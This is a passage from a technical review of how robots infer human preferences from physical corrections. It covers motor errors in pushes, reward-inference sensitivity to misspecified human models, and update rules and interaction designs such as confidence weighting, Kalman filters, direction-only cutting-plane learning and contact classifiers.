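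A robot whose model includes only noise will also greatly underestimate its error. After 20 repeats, it would calculate an SD of about 0.1 N for its estimate, but the offset typically makes that estimate wrong by 3 N.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out that choosing between two motions gives at most one bit. With the largest offset in the table, a push would give the robot about as much information as one reliable choice of that kind. At the other extreme, 3.3 bits may be more than people can express. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* reports that when people identify a stimulus from a set of alternatives, their answers carry about 2.5 bits on average. If people grade their intentions no more finely than that, they don't use all the precision of their muscles.

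No published study appears to have measured how many bits of information a physical correction to a real robot carries. Psychologists have measured this for other human actions since the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how Hick measured the information people process when choosing between responses, and how Fitts did the same for aimed movements.

The closest robot data come from the shape-placing task. Wang scored each method by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The robot assigned probabilities to places in a 40 by 60 cm area in 1 cm steps, and the target was a distribution around the true goal with an SD of 3 cm. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a robot that considered every place equally likely would score about 2.8, or 4 bits. The method that compared corrected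 and original motions point by point scored 0.07, so it recovered nearly all of the 4 bits the test could measure.

This rough conversion doesn't contradict the lower figures in the table. The people in that task could see the hole and keep adjusting until the shape was over it, so an error in force hardly affected where they stopped. Someone showing how strongly they prefer a low cup has no such visible target. The method in that task also learned from examples labeled with the true goal.

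### What survives and what doesn't

The measured direction of a firm push is usually right despite these errors. With an offset SD of 3 N and a noise SD of 0.5 N, a person who means to press down with 10 N will appear to push up only about once in 2,000 times. The chance rises to 5% for an intended push of 5 N and to 26% for one of 2 N. A firm push is therefore good evidence that something is wrong and of roughly which way to change it, provided the person meant to push at all. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) relies on little more than this, since it treats a correction as only a "noisy improvement" on the robot's motion.

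Once the errors are combined, the force of a push is a poor guide to how much the robot's mistake matters to the person. Suppose one person means to push with 10 N and another, who cares more, with 12 N. If each has their own unknown offset, the robot will rank them in the wrong order about 32% of the time. If the same person makes both pushes and their offset hasn't changed, it cancels out, and the robot gets the order wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Comparing one person's pushes with each other is much more reliable than comparing different people's pushes or comparing a push with a fixed scale.

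The small sideways components of a push are the least reliable. In the posture described earlier, a 20% error at the shoulder added 2.3 N towards the body to a 10 N downward push. If the person also pushed with 1 N to move the cup slightly away from them, the robot would measure 1.3 N towards them, so it would get the downward correction right but reverse the smaller one.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) derives a similar limit for a different kind of imperfect teacher, someone who is still learning to act well. It assumes only that this person has "no regret", meaning that in the long run their choices do about as well on average as the best fixed strategy. An observer can then infer which action the person prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how the other actions compare. Stronger assumptions, such as the exponential model described earlier, do allow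 guarantees about the size of the preferences. But the paper notes that someone who fits that model perfectly would have to know the exact value of every action, which is unrealistic for a person with limited abilities.

### When the model of the person is wrong

No robot will have an exact model of its user, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the preferences the robot infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen. Their results concern reward functions, the general name for scores like the robot's weighted sum of features.

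The bad case applies whenever actions can vary continuously, as pushes do. For any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences the robot would get badly wrong. The proof constructs this person to fit the data. For example, the robot might see one push of 10 N, when people with one extreme preference are far more likely than the model predicts to push with almost exactly that force. These people otherwise behave as the model predicts, so the model is almost perfect on average but fails on the one push the robot saw. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

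Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as one varies the preference weights, the logarithm of the probability of an observed action must form a single peak that curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in the weights} \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the person's true behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. A better model therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error.

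In the push example, suppose the unknown weight is the meant force and the robot's model leaves out a 3 N offset. With a noise SD of 0.5 N, $c$ is $1/0.5^2 = 4$ and $D$ is $3^2/(2 \times 0.5^2) = 18$. The bound is then 9, the square of the offset, and the actual error equals the bound. The theorem rules out an error much larger than the bias, but it doesn't remove the bias.

The simplified rule of Bajcsy and colleagues doesn't meet the condition. Its approximation makes the log-probability of a correction linear in the weights, so it has no peak. The assumption that the true weights lie near the initial guess adds the missing curvature. The learning rate limits how far one update can move the weights, but repeated updates can still move them far.

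Hong and colleagues also ran tests in simple grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated people who underestimated chance events, gave too much weight to immediate rewards or were still learning to play. In every case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then trained a program to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the estimate of the pad's position became steadily more accurate. This result is encouraging, but the program imitated the players' pooled behaviour, so the test provides little evidence about differences between individuals.

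Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring error as the distance between two sets of weights. Weights of +0.01 and −0.01 on cup height are very close but favour opposite motions. If height is the only feature, weights of 1 and 10 favour the same motion despite being far apart. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving.

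By this measure, even a slight difference between observed and predicted behaviour can produce a large error in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with preferences, including the exponential one. Someone who barely prefers a high cup behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers a low one, so a tiny disturbance can make the robot confuse them. A slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount the future, or about how actions affect the world, can also produce a large error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment, finds that none of the three standard models of behaviour is robust to small disturbances.

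The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask what can go wrong across all possible reward functions, and they acknowledge that restricting that set might avoid some of their negative results. A robot that only chooses weights for three well-chosen features has far fewer ways to go wrong, as long as those features include what the person cares about. The weights +0.01 and −0.01 in the example both describe someone who hardly cares about height, so confusing them does that person little harm. The mistake is more dangerous if the robot later uses the weight where height has a much larger effect.

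*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the conditions under which an expert demonstrates a task, such as the weight or friction of an object. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert fits the exponential model with a known noise level, the loss from using the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. If the expert doesn't fit the model, the guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour, so the size of the mismatch limits the harm, as it does with an offset.

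### Calibrating to a person

The simplest form of calibration estimates how noisy a person is. In the exponential model, a number $\beta$ multiplies the value of each action. A high $\beta$ describes someone who almost always picks the best action, and a $\beta$ of zero describes someone who picks at random. Many researchers set $\beta$ to 1 instead of estimating it.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether fitting $\beta$ to the person helps. They gave simulated people goals that the robot already knew, collected their feedback and chose the $\beta$ that best explained it. The robot then used this value to infer unknown goals. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted value worked much better than the default and nearly as well as the true one.

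Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. In the earlier example, the robot starts with a 50% probability that a person wants the cup low. If the person lifts it by mistake, that probability falls to 21% with a $\beta$ of 1 but below 1% with a $\beta$ of 3, and the robot will then need much more evidence to recover.

Skalse and Abate find that a wrong noise level does no harm, which seems to conflict with this result. But they assume that the robot has seen the person's whole pattern of behaviour, in which case a wrong $\beta$ only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. Ghosal and colleagues' robot had five pieces of feedback, so a single mistake had a large effect, as it would for a robot learning from a few pushes.

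Fitting $\beta$ can't fully correct a systematic error. It helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments, but not with people who were too optimistic about outcomes. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. In a study with seven real people, fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult, but not from comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The study didn't include physical pushes.

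In the push example, a robot with a fitted noise level would treat the unknown offset as extra noise, giving a total SD of about 3 N. That is about right for one push. But the robot's calculation would assume that this noise averages out, so after 20 repeats it would give an SD of 0.7 N, when the typical error would still be 3 N.

One response is to vary the assumed reliability from case to case. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for people's comparisons of language-model answers, giving less weight to comparisons that bias has probably affected. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) analyses feedback that is biased only in certain situations, and shows how a signal identifying those situations lets a learner concentrate its questions there. For a robot, such a signal might be tension in the user's arm.

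Knowing the bias itself is better still. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared robots that knew which kind of irrationality a simulated person had with robots that always assumed the exponential model. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. This fits the push example, where an offset of 3 N loses no information if the robot knows about it.

A robot can learn a person's offset quickly. If it knew what force the person meant on one test push, the information in their next push would rise from 0.94 to about 2.8 bits, and after four test pushes, to about 3.2 bits. The tests need at least two different forces to separate gain from offset. They help less if the errors later change. If tension or tiredness changes the offset by an amount with an SD of 1 N, the information falls to about 2.2 bits.

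The robot can't get this calibration from ordinary corrections alone. A person who always wants the cup a little lower can produce the same readings as a person whose arm always drags it down a little. Skalse and Abate cite a more general result from 2018, in which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to infer both a person's goals and their biases from the same behaviour. The robot needs some pushes made toward a known goal, such as lowering a cup to a marked height.

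Some uses may not need personal calibration. In Wang's test, five of the six methods inferred the goal about as well for people absent from the training data as for people in it. Those methods relied on how the arm moved rather than how hard people pushed it, so they avoided most of the errors that vary with a person's muscles.

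## Learning rules that discount unreliable parts of a correction

Measuring each user's errors takes time, so many researchers have instead changed the update rule to make the robot learn less from the unreliable parts of a push. The original rule changes the weight of every feature that the push altered. Later rules limit which weights change or by how much, or use only part of the information in a push.

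### Measuring unintended learning

To test a new rule, researchers need to know what each participant wanted, so they usually choose the preference themselves and show it to the participant. Losey and colleagues used several measures to compare what the robot learned with the chosen preference.

One measure is the dot product, which multiplies each learned weight by the correct one and adds the results. It rises as the two sets of weights line up, but errors in a feature whose correct weight is zero don't change it. If the correct weights are 0.5 for a low cup and 0 for tilt, the dot product is 0.25 whether a robot learns 0.5 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.3. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, can miss the same error because it also uses the correct weights. Losey and colleagues therefore also compared the cup's height and angle directly.

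They also recorded how the weights changed along the way. If the weight on tilt rises from 0 to 0.05 and a later push from the person returns it to 0, the final weight is right, but the total change of 0.10 includes both the mistake and its reversal. Counting the updates that moved a weight away from its right value also reveals such mistakes.

### Changing one weight at a time

The simplest remedy is to assume that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot could calculate how changing each weight would alter its best path, then pick the weight whose effect looked most like the person's correction. That calculation is too slow to do during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then finds the feature that the correction changed most and updates only that feature's weight.

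In the earlier example, a push changed the cup's closeness to the table by 0.4 and its tilt by 0.1, and the learning rate was 0.5. The new rule also raises the weight on closeness by 0.20, but it leaves the weight on tilt at zero instead of raising it to 0.05. The person can still teach the robot about several features, because the robot chooses which feature to update at every time step.

The rule works only if the features have comparable scales. If tilt were measured in degrees and height in metres, tilt would almost always seem to change more. The rule also fails when the accidental change is larger than the deliberate one, which becomes more likely as the robot improves. Suppose a person always accidentally drags the arm towards their body with 1.5 N, and equal forces change the height and distance features equally. While they press down with 10 N, the robot updates only the weight on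 height. Once the cup is nearly low enough, they press with only 1 N, so the robot updates only the weight on distance.

Losey and colleagues first tested the new rule on a simulated person who wanted a cup carried lower and didn't mind how close it came to their body. When this person pushed perfectly, both rules worked equally well. The researchers then added random variation and a tendency to pull the cup towards the body. The person then had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps with the original rule and 3.56 with the new one. Because the researchers chose the size of the pull, these figures show that the new rule can help, but not how much it would help with real people's corrections.

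They then asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm that carried a cup too high. In one task the height was the only fault, and in the other the cup was also at the wrong angle. The table shows how the one-at-a-time rule compared with the original.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and right weights (dot product) | No significant difference | Better |
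| Cup's angle on the final learned path | Closer to right | Closer to right |
| Cup's height on the final learned path | Further from right | Closer to right |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The rule did not significantly change how long or how hard people pushed. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more when the person has more to teach. The worse result for height in the simpler task may instead have occurred because the one-at-a-time rule discarded useful information about height whenever an accidental tilt briefly exceeded the change in height. The original rule would have kept that information.

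Participants said the one-at-a-time robot learned more of what they intended and that they had less to undo. But the experimenters had told them which rule the robot was using and how it worked. Knowing this may have influenced their ratings, and may also have led them to push more carefully along one feature at a time.

### Learning less from pushes that no known feature explains

Choosing one feature doesn't help if the feature the person cares about isn't on the robot's list. If someone pushes the robot's arm away from their body and the arm also drops slightly, a robot with no feature for distance from people may learn to carry things lower.

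Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use the person's effort to detect such cases. Someone who wants the arm lower has no reason to push it mostly sideways. For each push, the robot therefore calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the feature, and compares it with what the person did:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

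Here $u_H$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest sufficient one, and $k$ is the number of components in a push. The result, $\hat\beta$, uses only a single push to estimate the reliability number $\beta$ described earlier. A low value means the person used much more effort than the change in the feature required, so they probably wanted something else.

People often change several features by accident, so Bobu and colleagues calculate $\hat\beta$ separately for each feature. This also helps with some errors in direction. In the earlier example, too much torque at the shoulder added a 2.3 N pull towards the body to a 10 N downward push. In the table, the push is a force with three components.

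| Feature | Smallest sufficient push | Difference in squared force | $\hat\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup's height | 10 N | 5.3 | 0.28 |
| Distance from the person | 2.3 N | 100 | 0.015 |

The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and uses it to scale the update:

$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} + \alpha \times c \times \text{change in feature count}$$

The value of $c$ is roughly the probability that the person meant to correct that feature. The full formula also accounts for how much the feature changed, and the robot must solve it numerically. If $c$ were 0.9 for height and 0.1 for distance, the push would raise the weight on lowness by 0.18 instead of 0.20, and the weight on closeness by 0.005 instead of 0.05. After ten such pushes, the unintended change in the closeness weight would be about 0.05 instead of nearly 0.5.

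To find out which values of $\hat\beta$ to expect, Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting a robot arm that did not learn. They asked each person to change a particular feature, then calculated $\hat\beta$ with that feature either on the robot's list or missing from it. The values were significantly higher when the feature was on the list (p = 0.0017).

Another 12-person study tested the complete method. The robot carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks it had no feature for the fault. In those tasks, confidence weighting significantly reduced the difference between the robot's motion and the right one (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with confidence weighting. Unlike those in the one-at-a-time study, they didn't know how the two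 methods worked.

Confidence weighting does not correct the size of a push. If someone presses straight down but twice as hard as they meant to, the feature also changes more. No smaller push would have had the same effect, so the robot's confidence stays high. A steady drag towards the body would look equally efficient, even if the person made no deliberate push.

The formula can even penalise firm pushes. Doubling the force without changing its direction quadruples the difference in squared force, which cuts $\hat\beta$ to a quarter. Yet, as the previous section showed, a constant unintended force distorts the direction of a firm push less than that of a gentle one.

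### Keeping track of uncertainty

The original rule doesn't record how certain the robot is about each weight. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley replace the fixed learning rate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. In a simple case with one weight, where raising the weight by 1 raises the feature count by 1, the learning rate becomes

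$$K = \frac{P}{P + N}$$

where $P$ is the variance of the robot's current estimate and $N$ is the variance of the person's random errors. After each correction, the robot multiplies $P$ by $1 - K$. If $P$ starts at 1 and $N$ is 0.25, the learning rates for the first three corrections are 0.80, 0.44 and 0.31. An accidental push therefore does less damage if it comes after several good ones. The full method also adds a little uncertainty between corrections, because people may change their minds.

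When a robot learns weights for several features, it can be sure of one weight and unsure of another. Losey and O'Malley give the example of a person who pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from a laptop that sits near a table. A robot with a single best guess may learn to avoid both. One that tracks its uncertainty can be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table. It can then choose a starting position near the table, where the next correction will be more informative. If nobody is available to correct it, it can plan for the worst of several plausible sets of weights and avoid the table for now.

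The researchers tested the filter on simulated people in 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the robot's starting position. The robot learned faster and had less regret with the filter than with the original rule. The simulated people were "biased" because they corrected only the point on the path with the largest error, which broke the filter's assumption about random errors. But they always moved that point towards where they wanted it, so the test doesn't show how well the filter would work for someone whose arm always pulls the cup the wrong way.

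The filter's formulas assume that errors average to zero, so it would probably treat a lasting offset as a preference. In the simple version, the uncertainty $P$ also shrinks by the same amount whatever the person does, so the robot becomes just as confident after three pushes that contradict each other as after three that agree.

### Reading a sequence of pushes together

The grocery-bag study by Li and colleagues showed that separate pushes can mislead a robot if a later one repairs the side effects of an earlier one. Their method gives a whole sequence of $n$ pushes a single score for each possible set of weights:

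$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d^{\,n-i} R_i \;-\; \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert a_i \rVert^2$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of the path after push $i$, $a_i$ is the push itself, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily effort is penalized. When $d$ is less than 1, earlier paths count for less. The robot then compares $D$ with the best achievable total for those weights.

This can help when someone overshoots. Suppose a person pushes a cup down by 10 cm and then pulls it back up by 5 cm. The robot has to infer whether they want it 10 cm or 5 cm lower. A path loses one point for each centimetre of error. The example leaves out effort for simplicity.

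| Person wants the cup | Score after the push | Score after the pull | Equal weight | $d = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm lower | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 5 cm lower | −5 | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |

If both paths count equally, the robot can't choose. If the earlier path counts half as much, it correctly favours 5 cm.

Using only the final path would also give the right answer here. In an online study, Li and colleagues had 15 people steer simulated robots with arrow keys. Using only the final path worked about as well as using the whole sequence with one robot, but much worse with two robots that had to stay in formation. A single cup-carrying arm may therefore gain little accuracy from the more complicated method, although that method could let it learn before the task ends.

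The method doesn't remove errors that occur in every push. If someone drags the cup towards their body each time and never pulls it back, the whole sequence fits a preference for keeping the cup close. The effort cost $\gamma$ is also fixed, so the robot may misread a person who pushes less because they are tired.

### Keeping repeated updates stable

A learning rule can also fail because each of its corrections overshoots by more than the last. Stability analysis tests whether errors in a repeated process will shrink or grow. Ngui and colleagues describe StROL, a 2024 method that uses this analysis to make online learning more robust to noisy and imperfect feedback.

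The earlier example of a person who sees the cup's height after each correction shows what such an analysis can achieve. The person pushes with 5 N for every centimetre of error, multiplied by their gain $g$, and each newton changes the planned height by $\eta$ centimetres. With a constant unintended force $o$, the next error is

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - 5g\eta)\,e - \eta\,o$$

The errors settle only if $5g\eta$ is between 0 and 2. Halving $\eta$ from the earlier value of 0.1 raises the limit on the gain from 4 to 8, but slows learning for most people. When the errors do settle, the remaining error is $-o/(5g)$, which doesn't depend on $\eta$, so the cup in the earlier example ends up just as far below the right height with either value.

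Reducing the learning rate is the simplest way to stabilise an update, and StROL may do better. But the example shows that a stable rule can still converge to the wrong answer.

### Using only the direction of a push

The directional method of Jin and colleagues uses only the direction of a push, so errors in its size do not affect what the robot learns. The push must point within 90 degrees of the direction that would improve the motion fastest, as half of all possible pushes do.

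The method works by elimination, like guessing a number when somebody says "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Suppose the right weight on keeping a cup low is between 0 and 1. The robot tries 0.5, and the person pushes the cup down, so the weight must be above 0.5. The robot then tries 0.75, and the person lifts the cup, so the weight must be between 0.5 and 0.75. After five corrections, the remaining range is 1/32 as wide as the original.

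With several weights, each push rules out a region instead of part of a line. The right weights $\theta^*$ must satisfy

$$h \cdot \theta^* + b < 0$$

where the robot calculates $h$ and $b$ from the push and its current path. The boundary of this region is a flat surface, or plane, that passes through the robot's current guess, so mathematicians call this a cutting-plane method. Doubling the push doubles both $h$ and $b$, which leaves the boundary where it was. A 5 N push and a 50 N push in the same direction therefore teach the robot exactly the same thing.

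The robot's next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. Each cut then removes at least $1/r$ of the region's volume, where $r$ is the number of weights. With three weights, at most 1.7% of the original volume remains after ten corrections.

Jin and colleagues compared this method with the original rule in a study of 17 people. Participants used a keyboard to guide a simulated arm around an obstacle and a simulated drone through a gate. For the original rule, the size of a correction depended on how long they held down a key.

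| Game | Success rate, direction only | Success rate, original rule | Corrections needed, direction only | Corrections needed, original rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 98% | 80% | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Drone | 94% | 82% | 3.3 | 12.2 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the results may not apply to pushing a real robot arm. Each key stood for a fixed direction, so participants could choose the wrong key but couldn't push at the wrong angle. The study therefore left out most of the errors in direction that people make when they push a robot arm by hand.

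The method tolerates moderate errors in direction, because the condition still holds if the push improves the motion overall. Suppose a person presses down with 10 N and accidentally pulls the cup towards their body with 2.3 N. If each newton downwards gains one point and each newton towards the body loses one, the push gains 7.7 points and the robot keeps the right weights in its search region. But if each newton towards the body loses five points, the push loses 1.5 points and the robot eliminates the right weights.

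Such a mistake is hard to undo because later cuts can only shrink the region further. In the number-guessing example, if the right weight is 0.6 and the first push accidentally points up, the robot rules out everything above 0.5 and can never reach 0.6. Under the original rule, a later push can reverse a bad update.

Pushes in the wrong direction also become more likely as the robot nears the right motion, because people then mean to push more gently, and an unintended force can more easily reverse a gentle push. Ignoring the amount of force removes the danger of pushing too far near the end, but it also makes the robot give these gentle pushes as much weight as firm ones.

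Jin and colleagues allow for noise by averaging several corrections before each cut. Averaging reduces random errors but leaves any constant bias in place. It also makes force matter again, because a hard push affects the average more than a gentle one unless the robot first scales them to the same size.

The method can also fail if a person's aims aren't consistent. Someone who is happy for the cup to pass on either side of a laptop may push it left on one trip and right on the next. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such corrections can violate their assumption.

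### What recent methods add

Wang's method and the ergodic method of Pang and colleagues, both described earlier, rely less on the exact size of a push but still depend on where the person moves the robot.

Ngui and colleagues avoid this by having people move virtual objects instead of the robot. In their test, a cup sat beside a laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of the learning programs could tell which object mattered when they used corrections to the robot's path, but one program learned nearly the right feature when they used examples in which the laptop moved away.

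The successful program received each object's position relative to the gripper as an input. Two others had to infer the relations between objects, and they learned to avoid too wide an area. The choice of learning program therefore matters even when the feedback is clearer. Moving virtual objects avoids the force of a moving arm, but it requires a separate teaching session instead of a quick push, and people can't easily use it to show preferences about the robot's own speed or posture.

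### Whether any rule models measured motor errors

Each of these learning rules makes a general assumption about what goes wrong in a correction, and none includes a gain, an offset or an arm stiffness taken from experiments on human movement.

| Rule | Assumption about people's pushes | Source of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One weight at a time | The intended feature changes most | Researchers' judgement |
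| Confidence weighting | People don't waste much effort on a known feature | Researchers' judgement, with expected values from 12 people |
| Kalman filter | Errors average zero | Standard model of noise |
| Whole sequence | People care about intermediate results and avoid wasted effort | Researchers' judgement |
| Direction only | Pushes point towards a better motion, at least on average | Researchers' judgement |

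Confidence weighting comes closest, because Bobu and colleagues used recordings of real pushes to set it up. Those recordings show how efficiently people change a feature, but not how the force they applied differed from the force they intended. The wearable elbow robot described in the section on fatigue estimates a person's available torque, but uses the estimate to decide how much to help, not to correct preference weights.

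A rule that modelled measured errors could be simple. The robot would convert each force reading into an estimate of what the person meant, then pass that estimate to any of the rules above:

$$F_{\text{estimated}} = \frac{F_{\text{measured}} - o}{g}$$

In the earlier example, the person had a gain of 0.9 and an offset of 6 N, so readings of 10.5 N and 42 N would become 5 N and 40 N. If each newton raises a weight by 0.02, the gentle push would raise it by 0.10 instead of 0.21, and the firm push would raise it by 0.80 instead of 0.84.

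Finding values that hold for a particular person, posture and task is difficult, and using the wrong ones could be worse than using none. If someone with no offset deliberately pushed down with 5 N and the robot subtracted 6 N, it would estimate a push of about 1 N upwards. Even a rule that used only direction would then learn the opposite of what the person wanted.

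## Interaction designs that reduce misreading in shared workspaces

Designers have also tried to improve the evidence that a learning rule receives. Force displays and human-like speed profiles can reduce unintended drag, and a robot that takes over from a tired user avoids learning from some weak pushes. Other designs change how the robot recognises a deliberate touch, what people feel when they push, what information the robot gives them afterwards, or what other kinds of feedback they can give.

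### Recognising deliberate touches

The simplest filter is a force threshold below which the robot ignores contact. In the earlier example of a long 1.5 N drag that outweighed a brief 10 N push, a 3 N threshold would leave only the push.

The threshold has to exceed the robot's own errors. For the Franka arm described earlier, the average error was equivalent to a 0.9 N push half a metre from the joint. If such errors are normally distributed, different thresholds would have the following effects.

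| Threshold | Readings from an untouched arm that exceed it | Largest correction ignored at 300 N/m | Largest correction ignored at 1500 N/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N | 1 in 13 | 0.7 cm | 0.1 cm |
| 3 N | 1 in 130 | 1.0 cm | 0.2 cm |
| 5 N | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 cm | 0.3 cm |

A force threshold ignores larger movements on a soft arm because a light push moves the arm further. With a 5 N threshold, someone could hold the cup 1.7 cm lower on the soft arm without teaching the robot anything. The threshold would also discard almost a third of the 31 distinguishable force levels between 2 and 40 N in the earlier ideal case. These would mostly be late corrections, since people push more gently as the robot gets closer to what they want.

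A threshold that works at first may later fail. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) points out that joint torque sensors with the same initial calibration can drift apart through wear, ageing or operating conditions. A threshold also can't filter out accidental bumps, because they may be more forceful than deliberate pushes.

Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, trained two neural networks to replace hand-set thresholds. The first detects whether anyone is touching the arm, and the second decides whether the touch is deliberate. Both use the size of the contact and how it changes over time, but not its direction. If someone deliberately pushes the gripper, the arm yields under admittance control. If they deliberately push elsewhere on the arm, its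 posture changes while the gripper continues its task. People can therefore show what they want to change by where they push. If the touch seems accidental, the arm moves away from the person.

The second network learned from about five minutes of recorded contact. It classified 89.3% of readings correctly for the person who provided the training data, but 81.6% for four new people. The published table doesn't label which axis shows the true type of contact, so each error rate for new people has two possible values.

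| Error with new people | If rows show the true type | If columns show the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate contact classified as accidental | 11% | 15% |
| Accidental contact classified as deliberate | 34% | 27% |

Whether such a classifier helps a learning robot depends on how often people bump into the robot. Suppose a person has to push one extra time when the robot ignores a correction, and two extra times when it accepts a bump, because a bump is twice as forceful as a normal correction and the person has to reverse its effect. If these error rates applied to whole touches instead of single readings, 100 touches would lead to the following number of extra pushes.

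| Accidental touches per 100 | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14 to 17 |
| 10 | 20 | 17 to 19 |
| 20 | 40 | about 23 |

On these assumptions, the classifier saves effort only if more than about 8 or 9% of touches are accidental. It could still be worth having for safety, because it makes the arm move away after a collision. But the arm would also move away from some people who were trying to correct it. If the robot treats uncorrected motion as approved, ignoring a push does more than waste effort, because the robot would also record an objection as approval.

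Delay is another problem. Lippi and colleagues explain that the networks need several readings before they can classify a touch, and in one demonstration the robot took up to a second to recognise a deliberate push. A half-second correction could be over by then. The robot could store the readings and learn from them afterwards, but it starts to yield only once it has recognised the push. Until then, the person pushes against a stiff arm, which can make the force misleadingly high.

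*A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found a similar gap between recorded and live performance. Its system combined touch and motion sensors to recognise what a person was doing with a robot. The system's F1 score, which penalises both missed detections and false alarms, was 95.6% on recorded data but 83.9% in live use. Most of the live errors were delays, partly because people took time to react and to reach the moving robot.

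Asking the person to mark each correction avoids the classification problem. In Compliant Residual DAgger, the nudging method described earlier, Xu and colleagues put a single key on the robot's handle that people used to record when a correction started and ended. A bump made without using the key wouldn't count as a correction. However, the person has to take hold of the handle first, so this suits planned teaching better than a quick push on a passing robot arm.

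### Letting people feel the robot's plan

Losey and colleagues kept some resistance in their learning robot so that people could feel where it was heading. The resistance can also show how much the robot has learned. Suppose the 300 N/m arm carries a cup 3.3 cm too high, and a person pushes down with 10 N to hold it at the right height. If the robot lowers its planned path by half that distance, the person needs only 5 N to keep the cup there. Once the plan is right, they don't have to push at all. People can't feel this change in an arm that goes limp when touched.

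Xu and colleagues tested whether this affects learning. In their design, the robot keeps a stiffness of about 1000 N/m and continues carrying out its policy while the person nudges it. They compared this with a take-over method, in which the stiffness dropped to zero when the correction began, giving the person full control of the arm. The robot learned from 50 corrected attempts with each method, then tried each task 20 times.

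| Task | Success before corrections | After take-over corrections | After nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a book upright | 40% | 55% | 100% |
| Fitting a belt onto two pulleys | 20% | 40% | 70% |

Robots that had learned from take-over corrections sometimes made large, erratic movements. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how abruptly control passes from the robot to the person, which means the recording can include movements the person didn't intend. People also don't instantly match the force the robot was applying. The difference between the methods is convincing for the book task, but for the belt task it is 14 successes against 8, which could be due to chance. Both tasks also had a clear right outcome, unlike the choice of how high to carry a cup.

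In the book task, the robot did best when its training emphasised the moments just after a correction began. It succeeded less often when the training also emphasised the moments just before, because those mostly showed the robot's mistakes. This fits the method of Pang and colleagues, which uses the motion before a push as an example of what to avoid.

Surgical instruments provide indirect evidence that feeling a force helps people control it. Surgeons who operate through long instruments or a remote-controlled robot can barely feel the tissue, if at all, and some newer devices restore this feeling through the handle. Alleblas, Vleugels and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of laparoscopic graspers with enhanced haptic feedback on applied forces*, asked 20 surgical residents and medical students to squeeze pieces of pig organ they couldn't see. Only 12 had complete force recordings. They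 used an average of 4.6 N without the feedback and 1.7 N with it, and all 12 used less force with it.

Miller, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces*, had 30 novices trace circles as gently as possible with a surgical robot. Their median maximum force was 6.43 N without feedback and 3.57 N with it. The force also varied less during each attempt, but speed and error rates didn't change significantly. In *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function* (Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues, 2023), six people moved grains of puffed rice, and their average grip force fell from 2.14 N to 0.63 N with feedback.

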